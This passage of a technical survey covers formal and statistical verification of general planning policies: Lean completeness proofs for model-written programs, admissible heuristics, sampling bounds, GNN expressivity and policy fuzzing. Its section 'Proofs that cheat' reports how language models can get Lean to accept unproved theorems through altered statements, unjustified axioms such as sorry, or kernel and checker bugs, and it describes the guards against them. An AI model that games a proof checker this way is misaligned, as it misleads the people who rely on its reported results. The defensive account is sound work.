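| Heavy | basic | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| Ferry | basic | 3 | 7 | 12 |
| Hiking | basic | 2 | 16 | 12 |
| Delivery | basic | 3 | 15 | 13 |
| Grippers | basic | 3 | 23 | 13 |
| Logistics | basic | 3 | 46 | 20 |
| Satellite | basic | 4 | 17 | 27 |
| Miconic | one lemma at a time | 11 | 27 | 25 |
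| Blocksworld | one lemma at a time | 24 | 42 | 30 |
| Goldminer | one lemma at a time | 36 | 71 | 47 |
| Spanner | one lemma at a time | 36 | 46 | 49 |
| Rovers | one lemma at a time | 45 | 66 | 54 |

The times cover writing the program and the proof, but not specifying the constraints and invariants. Earlier automatic proofs by abstraction covered only simpler tasks, such as Logistics with a single vehicle. Rovers is the most notable result, because the best Python program by Stein, Hodel and colleagues solved only 60% of the Rovers test instances, and nobody had argued by hand that any of their programs for the domain was complete.

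The model found no proof for Transport, although its program solved every easy and medium test instance from the 2023 competition. The program may well be complete. Failing to find a proof doesn't show whether it is, whereas a bad run found by policy predicate abstraction does show that a policy can fail.

### Proofs that cheat

A language model that has to make Lean accept something may find a way to do so without proving the theorem. Stein and colleagues guard against three kinds of cheating:

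- The model could change the statement, either directly or by redefining the notation it uses. Their pipeline rejects custom notation and macros, and it checks that the final code contains the theorem exactly as they wrote it.
- The proof could rest on an unjustified axiom. The keyword `sorry`, for instance, stands in for a missing proof and makes the result depend on a special axiom. The pipeline accepts only Lean's standard axioms.
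- The code could bypass the kernel, or exploit errors in the tool that checks it piece by piece. The pipeline therefore rebuilds the complete code from scratch and runs Lean's standalone checker on it.

These precautions address real failures. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes a bug in older versions of Lean that let a tactic report success although the theorem had never passed the kernel. At least three published proofs by a language model depended on this bug. In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026), one model appeared to have solved 18 of 659 problems, but a check of the axioms reduced the count to 10.

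The kernel can have bugs too. *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), in the Lean Language Reference, reports that Lean's developers fixed one in July 2026 that a malicious program could have used to get any theorem accepted. Patrick Hulin had found it with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that wrote the planning proofs. *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), released in August, fixed several more, including one that allowed a false proof that nanoda, an independently written checker, also accepted. The known exploits use code crafted for the purpose, so an ordinary induction about spanners is unlikely to trigger a bug by accident. Anyone who relies on the 12 proofs can also easily recheck them with a newer kernel and a second checker.

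A proof checker cannot verify that a theorem states what people intended. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), about Lean proofs in control engineering, notes that the kernel checks only proofs, so people still have to read the theorem statement. Here, they must read the validity constraints, which are much shorter than the proof.

### A follow-up that proves lower bounds

*LeanPlan* (Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues, October 2026) uses GPT-5.6 Sol to write heuristics instead of complete programs. It requires the heuristics to be admissible, meaning they never overestimate the number of actions left. With such a heuristic, the standard search algorithm A\* finds a shortest plan whenever it finishes.

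A heuristic *h* is admissible if it is 0 in goal states and no action lowers it by more than one. Along a plan with *k* actions, *h* then goes from its initial value to 0, dropping by at most one per action, so its initial value is at most *k*. Each condition concerns only single states or single steps, but the proof has to cover every reachable state of every instance in the family.

For Spanner, let *L* be the number of loose nuts, *C* the number of usable spanners that bob carries and *D* his distance from the gate. The model's heuristic is

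*h* = *L* + max(0, *L* − *C*) + *D*.

In the nine-object instance this gives 2 + 2 + 3 = 7, the exact length of the shortest plan. The heuristic also detects dead ends, such as the one bob enters by leaving location1 without its spanner. In a detected dead end, *h* returns a huge number *B* and the search discards the state. The theorem guarantees only that any plan from that state has at least *B* steps, not that no plan exists.

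The model succeeded in all 13 domains tested, averaging $17.30 and 70 minutes per domain. These included Transport and three new domains that it could not have seen in public training data. But admissibility is much weaker than completeness. Even a heuristic that always returns 0 is admissible, so the difficulty is finding a useful one. The search can also run out of time. With a limit of five minutes per instance, LeanPlan solved 72 of 90 test instances in Spanner and 14 of 90 in Transport.

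LeanPlan also handles the instance family differently. The model chooses the assumptions its proof needs, which all training instances must satisfy, and writes them as executable tests. LeanPlan runs these tests on every new instance and does not use the heuristic if any test fails. This happened for three of the 1,170 test instances.

### What this means for learned policies

These theorems concern programs that people can read, not the weights of a neural network, and each proof follows the structure of its program. For example, one loop picks up the spanners Bob needs at the gate, and an induction over that loop proves that he has enough.

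One could write a GNN as a Lean function with its weights as constants, run it until it reaches the goal or a step limit, and state the same completeness theorem about it. The proof would be much harder to find. For the GNN of Ståhlberg and colleagues, it would have to show that the network compares the values of successor states correctly for any number of objects. The undecidability results do not rule out such a proof for a particular network, but neither Stein and colleagues nor Pereira and colleagues attempt one. The network might also fail on some large instance, in which case the theorem would be false.

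A proved program can still be useful alongside a network. Since actions are deterministic, the network can propose a complete plan before bob moves, and a validator can check it. If the plan is invalid, the proved program supplies another. This combination solves every valid instance, and it gives a shorter plan than the program alone whenever the network finds one.

The program may be unable to take over once the network has started to act. The theorem covers only valid initial states, and bob may already have walked past a spanner that he needs. Using the program as a fallback during execution would require a stronger theorem, covering every state from which the goal is still reachable, and a test that keeps the network from leaving those states.

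### Other unsafe states and uncertain outcomes

If the unsafe states are the dead ends, the completeness theorem already implies safety. It does not guarantee other safety conditions. Suppose bob must never carry more than ten spanners. The proved program picks up every spanner on the path, so it breaks this rule whenever there are more than ten, even if there are only two nuts.

One could cover such a condition by defining *SafePlan*(π, *s*) in the same way as *ValidPlan*, requiring that neither *s* nor any later state is unsafe, and adding it to the conclusion of the theorem. The family's constraints would then have to exclude instances with eleven nuts, which would have no safe solution because Bob cannot put a spanner down or walk back. The program would also have to change, and the policy that stops collecting at ten spanners would be correct for the remaining instances.

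Uncertain outcomes require a bigger change, because *solve* fixes the whole plan in advance. If a pickup can fail and bob tries it only once before walking on, he may leave the spanner behind. The program would have to choose each action during execution, based on the current state, and the Lean definition of an action would have to return a set of possible next states.

Safety would then follow from an invariant that excludes all unsafe states and still holds after every possible outcome of the chosen action. The model already writes such proofs when it shows that actions preserve valid states. Reaching the goal needs an extra assumption, because a pickup could fail forever. Hofmann and Geffner assume that every outcome eventually occurs. Since each instance has finitely many states, it would then be enough to prove that from every state the program can reach, some sequence of outcomes leads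 to the goal.

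## Tests on sampled instances

None of the proofs described so far covers a neural general policy. The evidence for GNNs and ASNets comes from tests in which researchers generate instances, run the policy on each, and report its coverage, the share of instances it solves. Statistical methods can derive a guarantee from these results, but it differs from the guarantee a proof gives.

### What a clean series of tests shows

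Suppose a policy solves all *n* instances drawn independently from a fixed distribution. If its failure rate on that distribution is *p*, the
probability of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For *p* = 1% and *n* = 299, this is 0.99^299, or 4.95%, and it is smaller at higher failure rates. After 299 tests without a failure, one can therefore state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. The 95% describes the testing procedure, which passes a policy with a failure rate of 1% or more at most 5% of the time.

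| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The number of tests is roughly 3/*p*. A single failure among them raises the number needed for 1% from 299 to 473.

The calculation holds for any network, domain or number of possible instances, so 299 tests are enough even for an infinite family. But *p* depends on the distribution. For example, if the generator picks between one and ten nuts, the policy that stops collecting at ten spanners has a failure rate of zero and passes any number of tests. If the generator picks between one and 20 nuts with equal probability, the policy's failure rate is one half, and five tests have a 97% chance of exposing it.

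Sampling from all sizes does not solve the problem. No distribution can give infinitely many sizes the same probability, so every distribution has a size *N* above which all instances together have a probability of at most 0.01%. A policy that solves every instance up to size *N* and none beyond it has at least a 97% chance of passing 299 tests. The GNN policy that walks past every spanner once an instance has more than *N* objects is an example.

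The bound also requires a random sample, which competition instances are not, because their sizes follow a planned series. If they were a random sample, the 90 Spanner instances that Aichmüller and colleagues' best policy solved would rule out failure rates above 3.3%. Researchers who use test results to choose among several trained networks also need fresh instances to apply the bound to the network they choose.

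### How coverage changes with size

One improvement is to estimate coverage separately for each instance size. *Per-Domain Generalizing Policies* (Gros, Müller and colleagues, 2025) did this for GNN policies in nine domains, measuring size by the number of objects.

Gros and colleagues first changed how training selects its final network. Training produces a new version of the network after every pass through the data, and researchers usually keep the version that does best on a fixed set of validation instances slightly larger than the training instances. Gros and colleagues instead generate ten validation instances of the next larger size, then ten of the size after that, and continue until the policy solves fewer than 30% of them. They keep the version with the highest total coverage.

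The final test starts at the smallest instance size. At each size, a program generates instances until the estimated coverage is within five percentage points of the true value with 90% confidence. When coverage is near 50%, this takes about 270 runs. Testing ends when coverage is below 30% at two sizes in a row.

Each estimate still depends on how the program picks instances of a given size. In Childsnack, an instance with *c* children, *t* trays and *s* sandwiches has 3*c* + *t* + *s* + 3 objects, and there must be at least as many sandwiches as children. The program lists all combinations that give the required size and picks one at random. For 30 objects, there are 78 combinations with at least one of each, and only three of them have six children, which is the maximum. A policy that failed only when there were six children would have a coverage of 96% at this size.

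The table compares two versions from the same training run, one selected by coverage on a fixed validation set and one by the new method. The last two columns give the largest size each version reached before its coverage fell below 30%.

| Domain | Objects in training | Fixed validation | Growing validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 7–14 | 24 | 59 |
| Childsnack | 8–15 | 54 | 95 |
| Ferry | 8–15 | 57 | 148 |
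| Gripper | 8–15 | 27 | 74 |
| Logistics | 8–15 | 15 | 29 |
| Rovers | 10–17 | 27 | 32 |
| Satellite | 8–15 | 27 | 32 |
| Transport | 8–15 | 37 | 67 |
| Visitall | 4–49 | 196 | 484 |

Gros and colleagues stopped the Ferry test early, when the second version's coverage had levelled off above 30%. In the other eight domains, coverage fell below the threshold. In Logistics, Rovers and Satellite, this happened at only about twice the largest training size. The two columns also show that coverage on small instances can be a poor guide to coverage on larger ones. Both Blocksworld versions came from one training run. The first was the best available on 15 to 17 blocks, but it failed on most instances soon after 24 blocks, while the second continued to 59.

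A run counts as a failure if it exceeds a step limit, which in Blocksworld was 120 plus the number of blocks. Such figures therefore don't distinguish a policy that would have reached the goal later from one that never would.

Second, if the first few runs at a size all succeed, the measured variance is zero, the confidence interval has no width, and testing can stop at once. The published algorithm sets no minimum number of runs, so an estimate of 100% may rest on very few instances. Gros and colleagues left out Spanner and Miconic because every policy always achieved 100% there, making them uninteresting for comparing validation methods. They would be the most interesting domains for verification, since only a policy with no known failures is worth trying to prove correct.

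### Better policies and the limits of the test range

In a follow-up with the same main title, *Per-Domain Generalizing Policies*, Müller, Oster and colleagues (2026) trained networks to estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*), the length of the shortest plan that starts with action *a*, instead of *V*(*s*), as the earlier networks did. With *V*(*s*), the policy has to evaluate every state that one action can reach. The new networks estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) for all applicable actions in a single pass, which made decisions 4 to 18 times faster on average over ten domains, depending on the type of network.

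The *Q* networks generalised badly when trained in the usual way on optimal plans from a conventional planner. The training data only contained the values of actions that the planner had taken. One type of network predicted these values with an average error of just 0.54 steps, but its values for other actions differed from those for the planner's actions by only 0.71 on average, so its choice was often close to random. A low training error was therefore weak evidence of a good policy. Müller and colleagues added a penalty whenever the network rated an action the planner did not take as less than one step worse than the planner's choice. The average difference rose to 4.69.

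With the penalty, the best type of network stayed above 30% coverage in seven of the ten domains up to 100 objects, where the test ended. In Visitall, where the limit was 1,000 objects, it stayed above 30% up to 961. Staying above 30% is a weak requirement, though. In Rovers, the scores correspond to an average coverage of about 73% over all sizes from 10 to 100 objects.

The Childsnack policy had a perfect score, equivalent to 100% coverage at each of the 93 sizes from 8 to 100. On the competition's test set, which includes much larger instances, the same policy solved only 51%. Some of these failures may be due to the one-minute time limit rather than bad decisions.

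The opposite happened in Blocksworld. In the test by size, coverage fell below 30% after 54 blocks, where the limit is 154 steps. On the competition instances, which limited time and memory instead of steps, the policy solved 79%, with plans averaging 233 actions. The drop after 54 blocks is therefore probably due more to plans exceeding the step limit than to wrong decisions.

Whether coverage must eventually fall is disputed. In *Learning Per-Domain Generalizing Policies Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Müller, Oster and Gros (2025) predicted that it would in all but very simple domains, because instances differ more from the training set as they get larger. They tested their own Logistics policies only up to about 30 objects, and a year later the *Q* networks reached 100. This doesn't refute the prediction, and no finite series of tests could, because the prediction sets no size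 at which failures should begin.

### Testing unusual instances

An average over all instances of one size can hide a rare kind of instance on which the policy always fails. *Toward a General Framework for Evaluating Per-Domain Generalization* (Müller, Rudolph and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes also testing on chosen subsets. As in the later I2G method, the user describes a subset with a formula and a language model supplies the instance generator, here by rewriting the domain's existing one. The framework can run any kind of policy or program on these instances and estimate any property of the runs, such as coverage or plan length.

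Preliminary experiments compared a GNN policy with a Python program written by a language model, using 150 runs at each even number of objects from 10 to 100. In one subset of Transport, a single package had to be delivered over at most two roads, and a truck was already beside it. The policy and the program both solved every instance tested, regardless of the number of irrelevant trucks and packages. In a subset of Satellite where at least one satellite started with an instrument switched on, the bug described earlier reduced the program's coverage to between 40% and 80%.

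The second result also shows a weakness of the framework. The rewritten generator added a suitable satellite for every image, although the formula did not require one. This made the instances easier than they should have been, so the test covered only part of the subset. Unlike I2G, this version of the framework also did not check whether the instances were legal in the domain.

The statistical bound applies to each subset and size separately. If all 150 runs succeed, they rule out failure rates of 2% or more for that generator at that size. Testers also have to think of a subset before they can test it.

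### Failures that logic predicts

Some failures can be predicted from the limits of what a GNN can express. Standard GNNs cannot distinguish two states if no formula of C2, the counting logic with two variables, distinguishes them. Several experiments tested whether real networks fail where this theory predicts.

Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2021), in *Learning General Optimal Policies with Graph Neural Networks*, trained networks on 11 tasks with simple goals, such as clearing one block or delivering one package. C2 can express the exact distance to the goal in most of these tasks. The policies solved all 306 test instances, 300 of them with the shortest possible plan. The six longer plans were all in Rovers, the one task for which Ståhlberg and colleagues had worked out that C2 is not enough. It is not enough because each rover has its own map, so a statement that rover *r* can get from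 *x* to *y* involves three objects at once.

To isolate the cause, they built a smaller domain in which robot vacuum cleaners have to clean one spot, and generated 20 instances of each of three versions. When all robots shared one map, the network found the shortest plan in all 20 instances. When each robot had its own map, the network found it in only one, and limiting the number of robots to five raised this to four. The separate maps, rather than the number of robots, therefore caused the problem.

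The theory predicts that a standard GNN will have trouble if C2 cannot express what a policy needs, but a network may also fail to learn something that C2 can express. When Ståhlberg and colleagues combined messages by adding them instead of taking a smooth maximum, the networks solved only 270 of the 306 instances, and the theory does not explain the difference. With the smooth maximum, the networks solved all 306, but only eight of these instances were from Logistics, and eight successes rule out only failure rates above 31% in that domain.

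Ståhlberg and colleagues (2022) repaired such failures by adding facts to the state. In the full Logistics domain, a policy depends on which city a package is in when it is inside a truck, and deriving this takes three variables. Adding atoms for such facts raised coverage from 17 of 28 instances to all 28.

The policy achieved that perfect score with a memory of visited states, which the program used to stop it from revisiting them. Without the memory, coverage rose only from zero to four. Even with it, the plans were 5.6 times as long as the shortest ones on the instances where a planner could find a shortest plan. A rule against revisiting states can make a network that would otherwise go in circles wander until it finds the goal. This works in Logistics because every mistake is reversible, but in a domain with dead ends the memory could not undo a fatal step.

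A similar repair worked for Spanner\*, where the network had failed because distances exceeded its number of layers. Ståhlberg and colleagues added an atom for every pair of locations in which one is further along the path than the other. The network can then use a single layer to find the distance to the gate by counting the locations ahead. On 36 instances with at most 50 locations, a ten-layer network without the new atoms solved 12, while a two-layer network with them solved all 36. However, the number of atoms grows with the square of the path length, reaching about 10,000 for 100 locations.

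### Networks that go beyond two variables

Adding the right atoms by hand requires knowing which ones are missing. In *Learning More Expressive General Policies for Classical Planning Domains*, Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2024) changed the input so that the network can find such combinations itself. For 50 objects, full three-variable logic would need a vector for every triple of objects, or 125,000 vectors. Their network, R-GNN[*t*], has a vector for every pair, or 2,500.

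Pairs exchange information through triangles. If a package is in a truck and the truck is at a location, the network adds a triangle connecting the pairs (package, truck), (truck, location) and (package, location). The last pair then receives the information that the package is now at this location. If the goal requires the package to be there, the same pair also carries that fact, so the network can determine whether the truck has arrived at the right place. A standard GNN cannot determine this in the earlier example of two trucks that each carry one package. The number *t* controls how many such steps the network can combine, and *t* = 1 allows one.

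| Domain | Standard GNN | R-GNN[1] |
|---|---|---|
| Logistics | 10 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Visitall with coordinates | 5 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Grid | 9 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Rovers | 9 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Vacuum | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Gripper | 18 of 18 | 11 of 18 |

In Vacuum, both networks solved every instance, but the standard GNN needed 4,317 actions in total and R-GNN[1] only 192. Coverage alone would not have shown that the standard GNN was reaching the goal largely by accident. Gripper does not need R-GNN[1]'s extra expressiveness, and Ståhlberg and colleagues suspect that the many additional messages slowed training. They also tried a variant that includes all possible triangles, which is more expressive in theory but solved only 15 of the 20 Logistics instances.

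In *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods*, first presented in 2023, Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2025) reached a similar conclusion about policies trained by reinforcement learning. They attributed the failures on their benchmarks to the expressive limits of GNNs and to the conflict between short plans and general ones, rather than to the learning algorithms.

More expressive networks remove a known cause of failure, but their larger size is a drawback for verification. On the nine-object Spanner instance, a network with 64 numbers per pair of objects and 30 layers computes 155,520 intermediate numbers, nine times as many as the standard GNN.

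### Policies copied from small solved models

Another approach starts from small instances that a program has solved exactly. *1–2–3–Go! Policy Synthesis for Parameterized Markov Decision Processes* (Azeem, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) applies it to Markov decision processes (MDPs), which specify the probability of each outcome of each action. The aim is to maximize or minimize the probability of reaching certain states. The models are written in the PRISM language rather than PDDL, but they also form families, with parameters such as the number of processes in a network protocol.

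The method has three steps:

1. The model checker Storm computes an optimal policy for one or more small instances.
2. A program records which action this policy takes in each state that it can reach.
3. A standard algorithm learns a decision tree from these records. Each inner node compares one variable with a constant, and each leaf names an action.

The tree can then choose actions in an instance of any size. In one example, a token has to pass through a chain of *k* blocks, each with positions 0 and 1. At position 0, the token can move on or wait. At position 1, it can go back or leave the block, and leaving any block but the last carries a 50% risk of falling into a trap. From the chain with *k* = 1, the algorithm learns a tree that tests only the token's position, moving on at position 0 and leaving the block at position 1. This policy is optimal for every *k*, although its probability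 of success, 0.5^(*k* − 1), halves with each added block.

Azeem and colleagues tested 21 combinations of model, property and parameter, and the trees were close to optimal in 13. The table shows one success and two failures:

| Property | Parameter | Optimal probability | Learned tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A philosopher gets to eat (maximise) | 21 philosophers | 1 | 1 |
| | 34 philosophers | not computed | 1 |
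| All stations send without a collision (maximise) | 3 stations | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| | 5 stations | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| | 6 stations | not computed | 0.01 |
| Pac-Man meets a ghost (minimise) | 5 steps | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| | 25 steps | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| | 200 steps | 0.55 | 1.00 |

The tree for the stations fails because it can only test variables that exist in the small instances, while a good policy must account for every station. With six stations it does worse than randomly generated policies, which average 0.11. The Pac-Man policy fails because a strategy for surviving a few steps does not help with surviving many more.

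The tree is not guaranteed to be close to optimal on large instances, but one can evaluate it on a particular large instance. Once the tree has fixed every action, only the outcomes are random, and computing the resulting probability is easier than finding an optimal policy. Azeem and colleagues could usually compute this probability exactly, and in four cases they estimated it from simulated runs with a stated confidence. For 34 philosophers, Storm ran out of time or memory looking for an optimal policy, but the tree must be optimal because it achieves a probability of 1. This result does not show that the tree is optimal for 35 philosophers. Solving the smallest instances exactly does not establish a cutoff either, as the Pac-Man tree shows.

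### Deciding whether the policy is at fault

Testing on random instances is an inefficient way to find rare failures. Steinmetz, Fiser and colleagues (2022) search for them deliberately in *Debugging a Policy*. They adapt fuzzing, a software testing technique in which a program modifies inputs until one makes the software fail. Their method takes random walks from one state of an instance to reach others, then runs the policy from each. They bias the walks towards states where the policy does badly, or towards states unlike those already seen.

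Some failures start from states that no policy can solve. If a random walk leaves bob at the gate with one spanner and two loose nuts, for example, every policy will fail. Steinmetz and colleagues therefore call a state a bug only if some other policy would do better from there. Let *V*^π(*s*) be the result of running policy π from state *s*, such as the length of its plan, and *V*\*(*s*) the best result that any policy can achieve. The state is a bug if the two differ. The same definition works for other objectives, including reaching the goal at all or avoiding an unsafe state where possible.

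By this definition, the initial state of an instance with eleven nuts and eleven spanners is a bug for the policy that stops at ten, even though the policy's first steps are good. A bug in this sense means that something will go wrong later, but it does not identify the wrong decision. A narrower definition that counted only actions no optimal policy takes would miss some failures. For example, two neighbouring states might each be one step from the goal. Moving from either state to the other is harmless if the policy then goes to the goal. But a policy that always moves to the other state never reaches the goal, even though each of its moves could be part of a successful policy.

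Confirming a bug means showing that a better policy exists, which is as hard as planning itself. Steinmetz and colleagues therefore use test oracles, procedures that confirm some bugs but not all. They found that known methods for estimating plan lengths mostly could not serve as oracles. If the policy takes nine actions from some state, finding a plan with seven proves a bug and shows that the policy wastes at least two actions. A lower bound of seven is not enough, because the shortest plan might also have nine. Comparing the state with another one does not generally solve this problem.

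A lower bound can still rule out a bug. If the bound is also nine, the policy's plan is optimal and the state is not a bug. A state is also not a bug if a program proves that it is a dead end, since no policy could reach the goal from there.

Two kinds of oracle remain practical. One looks for improvements to the policy's own plan. The other applies to domains where every action can be undone. There, a random walk from a solvable state leads only to solvable states, since one can retrace the walk, so any failure to reach the goal is a bug in the policy. Steinmetz and colleagues used these methods to find bugs in ASNet policies, and biased random walks worked better than uninformed ones.

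When actions have uncertain outcomes, it is harder to tell whether a policy is at fault, because it may enter an unsafe state through bad luck alone. To show that the policy is to blame for a safety failure, an oracle has to find another policy that stays safe under every possible outcome. In a deterministic domain, a single safe plan is enough. A failure that depends on an unlikely outcome may also take many runs from the same state to appear.

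### What a found bug proves

A failed run on one legal instance refutes a guarantee for the whole family. The refutation needs no confidence level, and in a deterministic domain anyone can check it by repeating the run.

A bug found by fuzzing needs one more check, because the random walk may have reached a state that the policy would never enter. For example, Bob might be at location2 with no spanners, having walked past one that the policy always picks up. If he starts in the shed in every instance of the family, such a bug is not a counterexample to a guarantee for the family. The bug still matters if the policy may have to take over partway through a task, or if something can disturb its execution.

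Finding no bug proves much less than finding one, but random sampling has an advantage over fuzzing in this case. If a policy passes a series of random tests, the result bounds its failure rate for the distribution that produced them. Fuzzing gives no such bound, even for instances of the sizes it searched, because it picks states that look likely to cause trouble rather than a random sample of the instances the policy will meet. Finding no bug after fuzzing a million states may still be good reason for confidence.
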